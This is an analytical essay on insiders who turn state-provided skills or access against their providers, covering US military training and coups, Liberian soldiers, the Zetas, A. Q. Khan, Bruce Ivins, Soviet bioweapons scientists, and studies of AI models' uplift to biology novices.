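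Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while conventional courses stabilised civilian control. The proposed explanation is that training for domestic tasks draws soldiers into domestic politics. If this is right, a study that counts all trainees together mixes two opposite effects, and its result will depend on which courses were more common. This might partly explain why earlier researchers disagreed.

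A government under attack from rebels will want counterinsurgency training, and the attack may also give its generals more influence. A link between the training and the generals' influence could therefore come from the attack rather than the training. Scharpf and Savage address this by using the wide spread of counterinsurgency courses after the Cuban Revolution of 1959. The United States promoted these courses across the region, so their growth depended less on the politics of any one country.

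Romero and Martin, in *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, compared commanders instead of countries. They treated differences in where armies assigned officers from the School of the Americas as close to random. Commanders who had attended the school weakened democratic institutions and carried out more operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, without doing better against armed groups. This design is less open to the objection that unstable countries ask for more training, though it depends on the assignments having been close to random.

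According to Romero and Martin, the school's declassified manuals did not explicitly tell students to target civilians, but they blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population. A graduate could therefore do serious harm while believing that he was doing what the course had prepared him for. This makes it hard to tell whether a graduate who did such harm was applying his training or going against it.

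### A conflict between two lessons in Liberia

American courses teach foreign soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. These lessons conflict when a civilian leader orders soldiers to attack civilians. Liberia's president gave such an order in 1979, when protesters marched over the price of rice. Soldiers obeyed, and more than 40 people died. Anger within the army over the order contributed to a coup the following year.

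After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the country's army from nothing, largely through private contractors. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) used a survey experiment to find out how these soldiers would respond to the same kind of conflict. The figures below come from a draft of the article, *Mixed Messages* (Joyce 2021), which describes the design in detail.

A local firm surveyed 270 Liberian soldiers, about 15% of the force, in December 2017. A randomly chosen group heard a story in which the president orders the army to stop street protests that the police are already managing, and the commander refuses. Military leaders had helped write the story and considered the order clearly illegal. The other soldiers heard no story. All the soldiers then rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly they agreed that the army should put the security of the people above the security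 of the government.

American policy assumes that soldiers in this position will put the people first. But those who heard the story rated the people's security almost a quarter of a point lower than the others did. They were also twice as likely to choose an answer that put the army following its commander and sticking together first. Joyce calls this cohesion, and argues that soldiers fall back on it when their other principles clash. The comparison is rough, because the soldiers who heard no story answered a differently worded question about peacekeeping. The story had no clear effect on support for democracy.

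The soldiers with American training reacted most strongly to the story. Among soldiers who had not heard it, those with more American training supported human rights and democracy more. The training had apparently changed what they believed, but the belief weakened when acting on it might divide the army.

This comparison is much less certain than the main result. Only 49 of the 270 soldiers had no American training, and 22 of those heard the story. Nobody assigned the training at random. The trained soldiers had joined earlier, so longer service, rather than the training, might have made them more loyal to the army. The survey also measured what soldiers said about a story, and their behaviour in a real crisis might differ.

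When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if the two lessons conflicted, they answered "Egypt", referring to 2011, when Egypt's army refused to fire on protesters and let the president fall. In 2013 the same army overthrew his elected successor, under the command of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had spent a year at the US Army War College.

After the 2012 coup in Mali, General Carter Ham, head of US Africa Command, said the Americans had probably spent too little time on values and ethics. Joyce warned in the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that more training might make matters worse by strengthening cohesion. She proposed telling officers plainly that people come before governments, and building institutions such as military courts that can rule on whether an order is legal.

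Her own evidence gives little support to the first proposal. American instructors had already taught the Liberians to obey only legal orders, and the trained soldiers were still reluctant to put the people first. The second proposal looks more promising because it doesn't depend on each soldier keeping to their beliefs under pressure. But courts take years to build, and a ruler who gives illegal orders may not want them.

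### The Zetas

Unlike officers who lead coups, who need the army's support, the founders of the Zetas left the Mexican army and sold their skills to a criminal organisation. In the late 1990s Osiel Cárdenas Guillén, the leader of the Gulf Cartel, a drug-trafficking group in north-eastern Mexico, wanted armed men to protect him from rivals. He recruited Arturo Guzmán Decena, a soldier from the GAFE, a Mexican special-forces unit. Guzmán Decena deserted in 1997 and brought in other soldiers.

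Accounts usually put the Zetas' founding group at about 30 men, though some start with as few as 14. The longer lists may include men who joined later or came from ordinary army units, so "thirty special-forces deserters" is only a rough approximation.

The GAFE taught its soldiers marksmanship, ambushes, secure communications, intelligence gathering and rapid movement by air. Mexico used the unit against rebels and drug traffickers. The cartel could use the same skills against rival traffickers and the Mexican state, and its new gunmen also knew how the army would pursue them.

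The US Army trained members of the GAFE in the 1990s, including at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Many accounts say that the United States trained the founders of the Zetas, often naming Fort Bragg or the School of the Americas. But showing that a particular deserter was trained would take a record with his name, the course and the date. The timing is another reason for doubt, because American training of the unit expanded in about 1996 and Guzmán Decena deserted the next year.

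The founders of the Zetas could have learned American methods without meeting an American instructor. Armies expect soldiers who return from courses abroad to teach others, and this may have spread the methods through the GAFE. It is well established that the United States trained the unit, and this training plausibly had some influence on the founders, but that does not show that the United States trained the founders themselves.

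The cartel attracted soldiers mainly with money, because it could pay far more than the army paid an ordinary soldier. The Zetas later advertised openly, hanging banners in the border city of Nuevo Laredo in 2008 that invited serving and former soldiers to join and promised good pay, food and help for their families. The army could punish deserters only if it caught them, and the cartel could help them hide. An army quickly notices when a soldier deserts, but it can't tell from his absence alone whether he has joined a cartel or gone home.

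Thirty men were too few to fight the Mexican state for long, so they set up camps where they taught weapons handling and small-unit tactics to recruits, many of whom had never been soldiers. They also hired former members of the Kaibiles, Guatemala's special forces. As a result, most later Zetas had never passed the Mexican army's selection or served under its discipline.

The authorities reached the first leaders too late to undo this by removing them. Soldiers killed Guzmán Decena in 2002 and captured Cárdenas in 2003, but the Zetas kept growing under Heriberto Lazcano, another army deserter. The cartel also lost control of the Zetas, who broke with it in 2010 and fought their former employers for territory across north-eastern Mexico.

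## A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Dutch nuclear industry in the 1970s. He went home with expert knowledge and very probably with copies of secret documents, whereas the founders of the Zetas took only their skills when they deserted. Khan used what he brought back to help Pakistan make material for nuclear weapons, and later supplied the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

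A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter uranium atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the slightly heavier ones. A plant with many centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, by repeating the process enough times, material for bombs.

According to *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study published by campaigners against the arms trade, Khan left Pakistan in 1961 to study in West Berlin, then moved to Delft in the Netherlands, and later took a doctorate in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO did research for Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan's job was to study the metals used in Urenco's centrifuges.

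### How his access grew

The Dutch security service checked Khan before he started work. Johan Remkes, the interior minister, described the check in a 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. He said that work at that level of secrecy would by then normally call for only a search of existing records. The service had also asked its Belgian counterpart, which had nothing on Khan.

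Khan reportedly offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, the year India first tested a nuclear device. If he decided to help Pakistan only then, he had no such plan to hide in 1972, and even a much more thorough check would have cleared him.

Khan's access then grew through favours and assignments. VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) describes a secret government report from July 1979, which the Dutch radio programme had obtained. When FDO needed some manufacturing reports translated into English, Khan volunteered his wife and took the reports home, including some classified as confidential. A handwritten list of his assignments shows that from 1975 the translations covered the 4M, then the newest type of centrifuge. He also did metallurgical research for the 4M and often visited a related firm that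 made parts for it. The investigators concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

Khan was cleared for one job but was soon doing several others, and nobody seems to have decided that he should know so much. Each task was useful to FDO, and a colleague who offers free translation doesn't look like a threat. The laboratory was apparently lax with other people too. Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on Dutch nuclear power, notes that two Czech trainees may have had access to all the laboratory's secret centrifuge research from 1968.

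### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, worked with Khan and became suspicious of him. Veerman later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The fullest account of how Veerman responded is *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) on whether officials had mistreated him.

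In 1975 Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing happened, he rang again. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager during a car journey, but only in vague terms, because he knew the manager got on well with Khan.

The Economic Affairs ministry also suspected Khan. According to Slijper, he had behaved oddly at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975. A security official at the ministry urged FDO to move Khan off centrifuge work, and it did so that year. A limited inquiry found no grounds for doing more. Khan kept his job, his friends in the industry and any material he had at home. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back. His employment formally ended in March 1976.

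Veerman made his first detailed report in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, to the parent company's directors and an officer of the security service. In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph items that were state secrets. Veerman later told the security service that a director had advised him to burn the letter. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work, and he left in July 1978.

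Veerman's accounts varied. He told the police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but a government working group dated the warning to September 1976. Both versions are partly right because of the anonymous calls. In 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that FDO had dismissed Veerman because of his reports. He had also said that the security service interviewed him about 30 times, but the Dutch interior ministry found evidence of only three interviews.

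His position explains why the warnings achieved so little. He first took them to the company, FDO, which stood to lose its place in a secret government project if they were true and was still doing business with Khan. A lawyer who had defended FDO recalled that prosecutors investigated it for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request after Khan left.

### The conviction and its annulment

The affair became public in 1979, when the German broadcaster ZDF reported it, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the SP, a Dutch left-wing party. That December a British MP asked why the Dutch had not told their partners in Urenco "for four long years", according to Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament. In February 1980 the Dutch government published a report saying that its investigators could not prove that Khan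 had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on. Kernenergie in Nederland notes that this version did not mention the 4M. The government did not release the 1979 original until December 2005, with names blacked out.

Prosecutors charged Khan in 1981 with taking secret information. On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court annulled the verdict on 28 March 1985 because the summons was void, and prosecutors dropped the case that August. These dates come from the Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), an inquiry by the archives inspectorate into why the court file had gone missing. The inspectors thought someone might have destroyed the file but could not tell whether anyone had.

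The summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told the Dutch House of Representatives in 2006 that a second trial had seemed pointless because Pakistan would not extradite him. That reason is less convincing because Khan kept visiting the Netherlands. The authorities let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds, and in December 1988 they detained and deported him.

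Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, suggested in 2005 that the CIA had wanted Khan left free so that it could follow him. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, cites a New York Times report that the agency had twice held the Dutch back from arresting him. Donner replied that Lubbers was only speculating and that the ministry's files showed no foreign interference. A quiet request between intelligence services might not appear in those files, so the question remains open. If the story is true, the Dutch knew enough to arrest Khan and chose not to.

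### What he took and what he knew

Dutch ministers have maintained that Khan probably took no blueprints. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, told the Tweede Kamer that Khan took knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them, and mostly reconstructed the rest. As evidence, Brinkhorst pointed out that Khan later wrote to ask for details he lacked.

But someone who had drawings and found them incomplete would probably have written such letters too. Khan took classified reports home, and if Veerman's account is right, he had drawings there too. Slijper traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, largely to Dutch designs and its faster successor, the P-2, to a German design whose documents Khan had translated. Reconstructing two machines from memory would be hard, so he probably had copies, though nobody has shown exactly which ones and an inventory at FDO would not have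 settled the matter.

The drawings would have spared Pakistan years of work on designs that fail. The list of suppliers was also valuable, because Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts. A cable from the American embassy, published by the National Security Archive, reports a claim that the Dutch firm Van Doorne's Transmissie sold Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuges without an export licence in 1976, within about a year of Khan's departure. A court acquitted the firm in 1984.

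Khan knew how to use all this. He could read the drawings, judge whether a substitute metal would do, and tell his staff what to order, although building a working machine also took hands-on skill that they had to develop themselves. His friend Henk Slebos, who had studied metallurgy with him at Delft, flew to Pakistan in late 1976 to help with technical problems and became one of his main suppliers. Slebos said that he had delivered "the whole range from electronics to the construction materials" and that all of it was legal to trade. A Dutch court nevertheless sentenced him to 12 months in 1985 for illegal exports, though Slijper reports that he only had to pay a fine. He kept trading, and another court convicted him in 2005.

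Once Khan had left, the Dutch could not recover his knowledge or any copies. They could still have made the supplier list less useful, because each order needed a company willing to fill it and a government willing to let the goods leave. Europe later introduced export controls of this kind. Brinkhorst described a rule that lets officials require a licence even for unlisted goods if they have reason for suspicion. He conceded that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control.

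Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in 1972, when he was president. Pakistan was trying to make bombs from plutonium, and Khan gave it a second route, enriching uranium in centrifuges, which produced the first weapons material in the 1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan now ran a laboratory named after him, with his own budget and foreign suppliers and little outside auditing. Pakistan depended on him much as FDO had, but had given him far more power.

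Khan's network first sold centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987, at a meeting in Dubai. Libya became a customer in the 1990s and bought complete centrifuges, parts for thousands more, and a warhead design. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler when Khan confessed. In October 2003 the authorities seized the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. In early 2004 Khan confessed on television and took sole responsibility, and Musharraf pardoned him.

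This diversion went on for about 16 years before it became public. Libya gave up its equipment, but Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought and developed it further.

It is hard to establish how much the Pakistani state knew, because almost everyone who could say has a motive to lie. Khan's confession protected the army, and he made it while in the army's power. In 2008 he retracted it and said the army had known all about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. By then he was under house arrest and had good reason to blame Musharraf, whose spokesmen denied the claim. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan directly, perhaps to hide official involvement or perhaps only to protect the secrets of its own arsenal.

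The Pakistani state's involvement in Khan's sales probably differed by customer. North Korea was selling Pakistan missiles in a deal between governments, and it would have been difficult to fly centrifuges there without the army's knowledge. For Iran, the evidence of state involvement is mainly reports that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, favoured nuclear cooperation, which he denied. The sales to Libya look most like private business, since workshops in several countries made many of the parts and the network shipped them through Dubai. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, which suggests that the government knew something was wrong at least two years before the ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was seized.

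If the generals approved a sale, Khan was carrying out his provider's policy. If they did not, he defected for a second time, and Pakistan repeated the Dutch mistake with less excuse, because it knew how he had acquired the designs.

### Does peaceful nuclear aid spread weapons?

Khan abused a civilian job, but governments also deliberately share civilian nuclear technology. Zia Mian, in his foreword to Slijper, notes that the United States trained more than 1,000 Indian nuclear scientists and engineers, and that India took the plutonium for its first bomb from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

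For *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether such cases are typical. States that had received more of this cooperation were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that every kind of civilian aid carries some of this risk, because it leaves a country with trained people and equipment, which make a bomb look cheaper and tempt leaders who feel threatened to try building one.

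*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology. Much of its help concerns medicine or farming. Brown and Kaplow separated out projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment, and found that states receiving more of that help were more likely to pursue weapons. Their measure fits the proposed mechanism better than a count of all agreements, because people learn very little about making bomb material from working on a cancer clinic.

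Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig and others disputed Fuhrmann's conclusion in the journal *International Security* in 2010. One reason to doubt it is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civilian help, so the ambition may cause the aid. Another is that some agreements led to few deliveries. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined a narrower kind of help. It found that states were more likely to acquire weapons if another state had given them bomb designs, weapons-grade material or help with plants to make it, a category that includes what Khan sold.

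Only about 15 states began serious weapons programmes between 1950 and 2000, so reclassifying two or three can change these studies' results. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, retested dozens of supposed causes and found that most did little to predict which states would seek weapons.

Miller (2017), by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons than other states. He accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also have political effects that discourage proliferation. They attract attention, so a secret weapons effort is more likely to be discovered, and they make sanctions more damaging because power stations often need foreign fuel and parts.

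Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which had nothing to do with power stations, while Miller looked at energy programmes. Aid could also raise the risk of a weapons programme a lot and still leave it low. Fifteen new weapons programmes in some 6,700 country-years is a yearly risk of about 0.2% per country. If aid tripled that risk (an invented figure), about 94% of recipients would still not start a weapons programme within ten years. Fuhrmann's evidence justifies caution about enrichment technology, but is much too weak to show that any particular recipient will build a bomb. Miller's is good evidence against treating every new power station as a warning sign.

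Neither study's method would have revealed the danger from Khan. The Netherlands had no agreement to share centrifuges with Pakistan, so his theft would not appear in a count of cooperation. In Miller's comparison, the Netherlands is a reassuring case because it had nuclear power but never sought a bomb.

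## Biological weapons scientists: Bruce Ivins and the former Soviet programme

Khan needed a government and a long list of foreign suppliers to turn centrifuge designs into material for bombs. A microbiologist who works with a dangerous pathogen may need only the laboratory he already has, because he can grow a small sample into a large one.

In September and October 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that often kills people who breathe in the spores. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Notes in the envelopes included the lines "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so investigators had to consider foreign states and terrorist groups as well as lone attackers.

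The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, acting alone, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins was a senior scientist at USAMRIID, the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines since being hired in 1980. Testing these vaccines requires the live bacterium, so his approved work gave him most of what an attacker would want.

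### The case against Ivins

By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores that Ivins had created and looked after. They investigated everyone with access to the flask, or to the samples he had sent to two other laboratories, and ruled out all but Ivins. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he had not usually done before and did not do afterwards, and he could not explain why. The Justice Department said he also had a motive, because his vaccine programme was failing and the attacks revived it. The sender had used a mailbox outside the Princeton office of a sorority that had obsessed Ivins for decades.

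Investigators had earlier suspected Steven Hatfill, who worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999. They cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. Saathoff (2023) says in *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* that the government paid Hatfill almost $6 million.

No court tested the evidence against Ivins, because he died of an overdose on 29 July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. A National Research Council committee later reviewed the science and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated".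 The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work.

Both can be right, but the committee's finding weakens the case more than the FBI's reply suggests. If the spores might not have come from the flask, ruling out everyone else who had access to it is weaker evidence against Ivins. The laboratory's poor records also make it harder to be sure who had access. PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty, Many Had Access to Anthrax* describes a security review by a team from Sandia, an American national laboratory. The staff database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left. No rules governed the movement of specimens between buildings, and a tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in another building. Ivins still looks like the most likely sender, mainly because of his unexplained nights in the laboratory, but a jury might well have had doubts.

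Better records might not have revealed a theft. The Sandia team found that the laboratory had little means of detecting whether someone had taken bacteria from its flasks. An auditor can count missiles, but a thief can take a trace of bacteria and grow more, leaving the original looking much the same.

### What the checks missed

In 2009 a federal judge, at the Justice Department's request, authorised a panel chaired by Saathoff, a psychiatrist, to study Ivins's psychiatric records. The panel concluded that Ivins's history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a "secret" security clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the army had known about it.

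The army could have found out about Ivins's psychiatric history. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story from 2011, reports that Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms but named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. He had also signed several waivers of his medical privacy. Background investigators neither interviewed the psychiatrist nor read her records. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that he wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorders on his clearance forms, and nobody asked what he meant. His therapists sent letters that should have caused alarm, but officials never read them because of their "length and illegibility".

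The people who had treated Ivins knew much more about him than his employer did. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, a psychiatrist who had treated him in the late 1970s wondered as soon as the attacks happened whether he was responsible, though she had not seen him for two decades. Saathoff says another therapist stopped treating him in 2000 because she feared he might kill someone.

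Ivins's colleagues knew him as a harmless eccentric who juggled at children's parties and wrote farewell poems. He received the Defense Department's highest civilian award in 2003, and the army granted him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the anthrax letters. In his final months at the laboratory, many colleagues noticed him deteriorating, and some saw a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it.

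Ivins could also avoid some of the monitoring because it relied on his own reports. Saathoff says Ivins caught anthrax through the skin in October 2001 and went to an outside doctor without telling the laboratory, although its rules required him to. According to the Justice Department, he later tested the building for spores without permission, found them only in his own work area, cleaned up and told nobody. The FBI also relied on him to supply samples from his flask as evidence, and the Justice Department considers those samples questionable.

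In November 2007, after the FBI had searched Ivins's house, the army withdrew his access to the strain used in the attacks. It barred him from all its laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. If Ivins committed the murders, he kept his access to the strain for six years afterwards.

The panel worked with hindsight, knowing that the FBI held Ivins responsible, and Saathoff had advised the FBI during the investigation. Very few people with a psychiatric history attack anyone, so an employer who rejected everyone with a diagnosis would mostly lose harmless staff and discourage others from seeking treatment. Ivins's specific behaviour was much more worrying than a diagnosis, because he had twice burgled sorority houses and had told therapists about plans to kill.

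### Personnel reliability programmes

A personnel reliability programme gives people access to dangerous weapons or materials only while they remain fit for the work. The American armed forces set up the first such programmes in the 1960s for people who handle nuclear weapons, and the army later introduced a version for its biological laboratories.

Before candidates get access, officials check their background, medical records and personnel records, interview them and test them for drugs. One named official then decides whether to certify them. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must then report changes such as heavy drinking, serious debt or threats, and certified people must report their own medical treatment. The official can suspend someone's access without proof of wrongdoing. Someone going through a divorce or starting a strong medicine can therefore stop handling the dangerous material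 for a month and then return. Colleagues may be more willing to report a friend if the likely result is a month of other duties rather than the end of a career.

Such a programme can detect people who become a threat after they are hired, but it depends on honest answers and on colleagues who speak up, and both failed in the Ivins case. The panel recommended that the army require medical waivers from everyone who seeks or holds a clearance, and that it train investigators to follow up warning signs. It also recommended that doctors with no previous relationship to the employee judge fitness for duty. One of Ivins's psychiatrists had recommended committing him to hospital involuntarily but, according to the panel, thought he should have full access to agents such as anthrax.

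Vetting rules changed slowly. CBS News reports that the army did not have to repeat its background investigations periodically until 2009. Culp (2013) notes that within a year of the Justice Department's naming Ivins, two expert panels judged the existing checks on pathogen researchers sufficient. He dismissed the official response as wishful thinking and cosmetic change. In October 2012 the government issued stricter rules, which require laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to assess the suitability of staff both before and after giving them access.

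Culp's criticism is fair when applied to the army, which had information it never read. It is less clear that every university laboratory should monitor its scientists' mental health. The scientists would lose a good deal of privacy, and nobody has shown that monitoring can identify the rare attacker among thousands of stressed researchers.

### Lessons from other insiders

Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons from insider attacks in many kinds of organisation, and the Ivins case supports several of them. They warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, or that staff will act on even the most obvious warning signs. Their main example of ignored signs is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of his superiors, who kept giving him good reviews. Removing him would have taken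 a lot of work, and he was about to be transferred to another base.

They also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. This is a good reason to look into worrying behaviour, but it does not show how many harmless employees had also worried somebody. Saboteurs are rare, so the harmless employees who worried somebody probably far outnumber them, just as most people rejected by a screen for rare spies are honest.

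Another of their lessons is to prepare for attacks that get through. After the anthrax letters, about 10,000 people who might have breathed in spores took antibiotics, which probably saved lives. The two worst-affected postal centres stayed closed for decontamination, one for two years and the other for more than three.

Bunn and Sagan use Ivins to argue that insiders can do great harm without malice. They think he wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax and may not have meant to kill or even sicken anyone, since he could have killed many more people if he had tried. The first notes fit this reading, because they told their readers to take penicillin. But the Justice Department's timeline counts against it. The sender posted the letters to the senators no earlier than 6 October, two days after officials had announced the first case of inhaled anthrax and a day after that patient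 died. Anyone following the news would have known by then that the letters could kill. The case still supports a narrower point, that a search for sympathy with al-Qaeda would not have found Ivins, because he had none.

### Soviet scientists after 1991

Ivins feared that his research programme would close, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons scientists lost theirs when the state that employed them collapsed. The Soviet government had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest such programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Some estimates put the workforce at about 60,000, though far fewer had skills that another country would want.

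The Soviet state had controlled its biological weapons scientists through secrecy, police surveillance and limits on travel, but also through good pay and status. After 1991 their salaries lost most of their value and often arrived months late. Worried that the scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea, Western governments began paying them.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre paid them directly so that their institutes could not keep the money. A sister centre in Kyiv did the same in Ukraine, and the US Department of Energy paired scientists with American companies. Scientists stood to lose their grants if they left for a weapons programme. The grants also allowed foreign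 partners to visit laboratories that had been closed to outsiders.

This monitoring was weak by the standards of a personnel reliability programme. Congress's auditors noted in 2001 that many scientists worked on their projects only part-time, and that the State Department did not track what they did the rest of the time. The selection of recipients was also loose. In 2007 the auditors reviewed 97 Energy Department projects and found that more than half the scientists involved had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015.

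In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists about their circumstances, their grants and whether they would consider working in various countries. About 20% said they would consider North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the grant programmes worked and should continue.

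The grants may explain only part of the difference. They were not awarded at random, and scientists who win Western grants probably speak better English, have more foreign contacts and can expect better jobs elsewhere, which would make North Korea less tempting. The survey also covered scientists in relevant fields, not just people who had made weapons.

Saying that one would consider a job is also very different from taking it, because a scientist needs an offer, permission to leave and a family willing to move or wait. Few confirmed cases have become public. *The New York Times* reported in 1998 that Iran had approached former Soviet germ-weapons scientists and that a handful had gone to work there. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The specialists were clearly willing to go, and border control rather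 than a grant stopped them.

There were probably more cases than the public ones, since a scientist could advise a foreign programme without moving abroad. Some respondents may also have hidden their willingness from the interviewers. If 20% of key scientists were willing, and we assume for illustration that there were 5,000 key scientists and that only one in 100 of the willing ever acted, ten would have sold their skills.

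### How much one scientist can pass on

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that hiring a few of them would help a new programme less than governments feared. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Often no single person has all of it, because each team member has learned a different part. A programme therefore needs managers who can keep the team together and let its members talk to one another, which is hard to do in secret.

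The Soviet Union's experience supports her argument. When it set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it had complete documents, plenty of money and experienced specialists to send there, but the work still took years. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that had recruited trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but harmed nobody.

These were attempts to build a production programme or to attack a city, and a smaller attack may need much less. If Ivins sent the letters, he killed five people without a team. He had a well-equipped laboratory and two decades of experience with anthrax, so his case doesn't contradict Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But it does show that the need for hands-on skill, which holds back outsiders and beginners, doesn't protect against an insider who already has that skill.

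### Whether AI models can replace practice

An AI model might lower this barrier if it could coach a beginner as an experienced colleague would. Models already do well on written tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, covers practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve from a textbook. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

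Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps people in the laboratory. Their randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), gave 153 novices tasks representing the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

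Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few to rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with models nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by more than three-quarters. Hong and colleagues also found that the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, though the plausible range included no improvement. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The models of mid-2025 seem to have helped novices somewhat, but not enough to make them competent laboratory workers.

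Developers have since released much more capable models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices were about four times as accurate with models as without, but its tasks were all done on a computer. The two results fit Ouagrham-Gormley's argument fairly well, because models helped a lot with finding and applying information but only a little with work that also took practice.

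Neither study shows how much a model helps a trained microbiologist, who already has the hands-on skill the novices lacked. Trained microbiologists are the kind of people a developer would approve for fuller help with biology.

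## Government hackers: Project Raven and the sale of Trenchant's exploits

Only a handful of Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for other governments. In the 2010s, more than a dozen former American intelligence staff moved to Abu Dhabi to work on Project Raven, a secret surveillance programme of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). At first they worked under a licence from the US government. Many used skills they had learned at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and had trained them to break into computers and phones.

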